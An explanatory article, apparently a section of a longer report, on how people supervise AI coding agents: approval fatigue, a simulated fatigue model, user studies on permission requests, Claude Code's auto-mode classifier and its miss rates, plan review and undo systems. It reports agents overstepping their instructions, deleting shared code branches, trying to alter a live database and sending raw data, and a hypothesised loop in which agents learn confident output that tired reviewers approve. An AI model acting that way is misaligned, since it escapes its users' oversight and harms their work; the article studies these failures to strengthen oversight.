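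Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if scrutiny had declined. A user who dislikes an action can refuse it in manual mode but has to interrupt in automatic mode, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

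Users' reasons for interrupting the agent are only weak evidence that they were paying attention to safety. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder notes that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns. That could be reasonable if those turns went well, but Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions users caught or missed, so we can't tell from its data whether they were complacent.

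How well a user can oversee an agent probably depends on the kind of mistake it makes. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and the longest last more than 45 minutes, so an attentive user can often stop an agent that is pursuing the wrong approach. But nobody can interrupt a command that empties a database in under a second. Experienced users may therefore have become better at supervising the direction of the work and worse at supervising individual actions.

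Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. A person appeared to be in the loop for 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These overall figures also don't show whether a person was in the loop for the irreversible actions, all of which could be among the other 27%.

Claude Code users approve everything in 20% to 40% of sessions, and automatic approval played a part in a similar share of the 80 damage reports (28%). The comparison is crude, because the reports cover many products and include flaws that harmed nobody, but it means the reports alone can't show that automatic approval is riskier than manual approval.

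### Can asking more often catch less?

If each request uses up some attention, a system that asks about everything may leave its reviewer too tired to notice the request that matters. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action:

*r*(ℓ) = max(*r*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − *s* × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far, *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring, *s* is the reliability lost with each further request, and *r*ₘᵢₙ is the minimum reliability. Turan sets *s* at 0.02 and *r*ₘᵢₙ at 0.2. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, but only 90% at the 30th request, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

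Turan applied the formula to 125 agent actions chosen to be hard to judge. An AI model had scored each action for risk, and the simulated system asked the reviewer about every action above a certain score.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when asking about everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
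| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation, and Turan did not test it on people. Turan acknowledges that the advantage of asking for approval less often follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake and that attention does not recover after a break. Turan labeled two-thirds of the actions as dangerous, a far larger share than a real reviewer would see.

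Asking for fewer approvals also helps only if the system chooses the right actions to ask about. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, one of them dangerous, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. If the system asks about all 100, the formula gives the reviewer a 56% chance of catching the dangerous one. If it asks only about the 30 that look riskiest, the reviewer has about a 99% chance of catching the dangerous action when it is among them. The overall chance of catching it rises to 89% if those 30 include it nine times out of ten, but falls to about 50% if they include it only half the time.

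The problem may grow when agents work in groups. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists among its concerns that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene.

### Do agents make people worse at overseeing them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current designs do lasting harm to the people who supervise agents. Users have to do their own work while checking an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than they can read them, so they begin to approve out of habit. The agent also does the work that would have kept their knowledge fresh, as Bainbridge's account of automation would predict.

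They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and use it in training. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could lead agents to produce more output like that, making the next reviewer's job even harder.

The first part of this argument has the most support, including from the survey of practitioners. The evidence on lost skill is mixed, since the colonoscopy studies conflict. The feedback loop is a reasonable worry, and there is related evidence that people prefer AI models that flatter them, but Mitchell and colleagues do not demonstrate the loop in an actual agent.

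Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Anthropic's usage data give some support to the view that people will adapt, because users did change how they supervise agents, though it is unclear whether they became better at it.

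Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not that they would solve the problem, because a tired person gets little from a longer explanation and no interface can fix an exhausting work schedule. The survey supports this, as 42% of respondents sometimes cut short or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

The last objection is that human oversight will become obsolete as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of why oversight is still needed. Anthropic's agents have deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and have tried to alter a live database.

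### Fewer requests and better ones

Asking people to approve fewer actions does not guarantee that they will consider each request more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided whether to allow each action, another decided only the cases that an AI model passed on, and the third set rules in advance.

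| | Approve every action | AI model reviews first | User's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules did worst. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

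They also approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. Fatigue would be expected to have the opposite effect. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything serious. But 18 requests in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, and Yan recruited some of this group separately, so people were not assigned to groups entirely at random. People might also have welcomed some of the actions, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved.

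The content of a request seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't detect the problem from the request alone.

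They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, in one of four formats.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
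| The same facts, with the consequence summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The summary for report.csv would explain that the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. In the signal detection model used earlier for rare faults, the volunteers' sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the summary. This means they got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just refusing more requests.

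Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether the summary helped more than the full log is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. People would probably miss a larger share of harmful requests in real use, where such requests are rare.

Better requests take longer to read, so a system can use them only if it makes few requests. At the median times, 100 short descriptions would take 27 minutes and 100 summaries would take 55.

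### Letting a classifier decide

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether to allow each action. Anthropic built the mode partly because users accept 93% of manual requests. Users therefore spend a lot of time clicking "yes", though they aren't necessarily careless, since most requests may deserve approval.

As Anthropic first described the system, the agent could read files and edit them inside the project without review, because reading changes nothing and version control can usually reverse an edit. Most other actions went to the classifier. It received the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations could not lead it to a bad decision. Claude Code also drops very broad standing permissions when it enters auto mode. In the invoice session, this would probably have sent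 `run reset` to the classifier.

A fast filter checks each action, and a slower review rechecks any that the filter flags. Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

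If 10 of 10,000 actions overstepped, the two stages together would stop about eight and block about 40 harmless actions. The fast filter alone would stop about nine but block roughly 850 harmless actions. The miss rate is estimated from only 52 cases, so the true rate for both stages together could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

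Anthropic considers the classifier a clear improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. Nobody has compared the classifier with human reviewers on the same actions, so it is unclear how many people belong in each group.

Auto mode has quickly become the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview that developers had to turn on. In recent versions, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode unless a setting or an organisation's configuration prevents it. The published error rates may be out of date, because Anthropic tested the classifier with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

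The mode leaves people with another rare duty. In Anthropic's original description, the agent stops and hands over to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. A user who had not been watching would have to work out what the agent had been trying to do, much like the captain who returned to the cockpit of Air France flight 447. Unlike an aircraft in flight, the agent can wait for an answer. If it is running unattended, the harness ends the session, which is a safe default as long as a half-finished job does no harm.

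Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Anthropic's usage research described such pauses as an important kind of oversight. In that research, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest.

### Reviewing plans and showing permissions

Reviewing a plan involves the user before the agent has changed anything. One careful decision can replace dozens of hurried ones, but only if the agent follows the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as an accurate guide to what the agent would do. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, though this preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

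In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan normally switches to auto mode as well, so a user who only meant to agree with the plan gives up approving later actions. Another option keeps manual approval of each edit.

Claude Code's terminal always shows the active mode in a status bar, which is better than hiding it, but experiments with pilots suggest that people often won't look at it. The controls can also confuse people, because Shift+Tab usually changes the mode but approves the plan when one is waiting for approval. On the Airbus A320, the same command similarly had different effects at different times. Someone used to older versions of Claude Code may also assume that a new session will ask before acting, because the notice about the new default appears only once in the terminal.

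The status bar shows the mode but not each standing permission, and a forgotten permission caused the damage at step 6. In the survey of practitioners, 56% wanted finer control over permissions and 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control across 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents.

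### Undo, friction and rotation

If the user can reverse an action, approving it by mistake matters much less. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what it did and undo it.

In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed less from the user.

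These results show that a user could still reject the harmful changes, but they don't show that a tired user would notice them in a long list. Undo also can't take back a sent email or a leaked password, so YoloFS asks the user for approval before the agent opens sensitive files.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction, such as having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or asking them what assumption their approval rests on. They also suggest regular breaks, rotating people between tasks, and planting known errors to check whether reviewers catch them. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of work. Some evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, and they would probably learn to click through an extra question if it came with every request.

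| Remedy | Evidence with AI agents | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer requests | Simulated day with 113 people, and a simulation of fatigue | The system may leave out the wrong ones |
| Better requests | Experiment with 80 people | They take longer to read |
| Classifier | Tests on real and artificial actions | It misses some overstepping |
| Plan review | Preferences only | The agent may depart from the plan |
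| Visible permissions | Surveys of what users want | People may not look |
| Undo | Tests of agents on 123 tasks | It can't reverse leaks or messages |
| Friction, breaks and rotation | Little direct evidence | Extra time and annoyance |

Undo seems the best safeguard to start with, because it works even if the person approving an action wasn't paying attention. In the invoice session, a recent copy of the database would have reduced step 6 to a short interruption. The upload at step 7 affected a colleague's work, so it also needed an approval request that the developer would not mistake for the other 39, such as "This will delete the three changes Maria made this morning."
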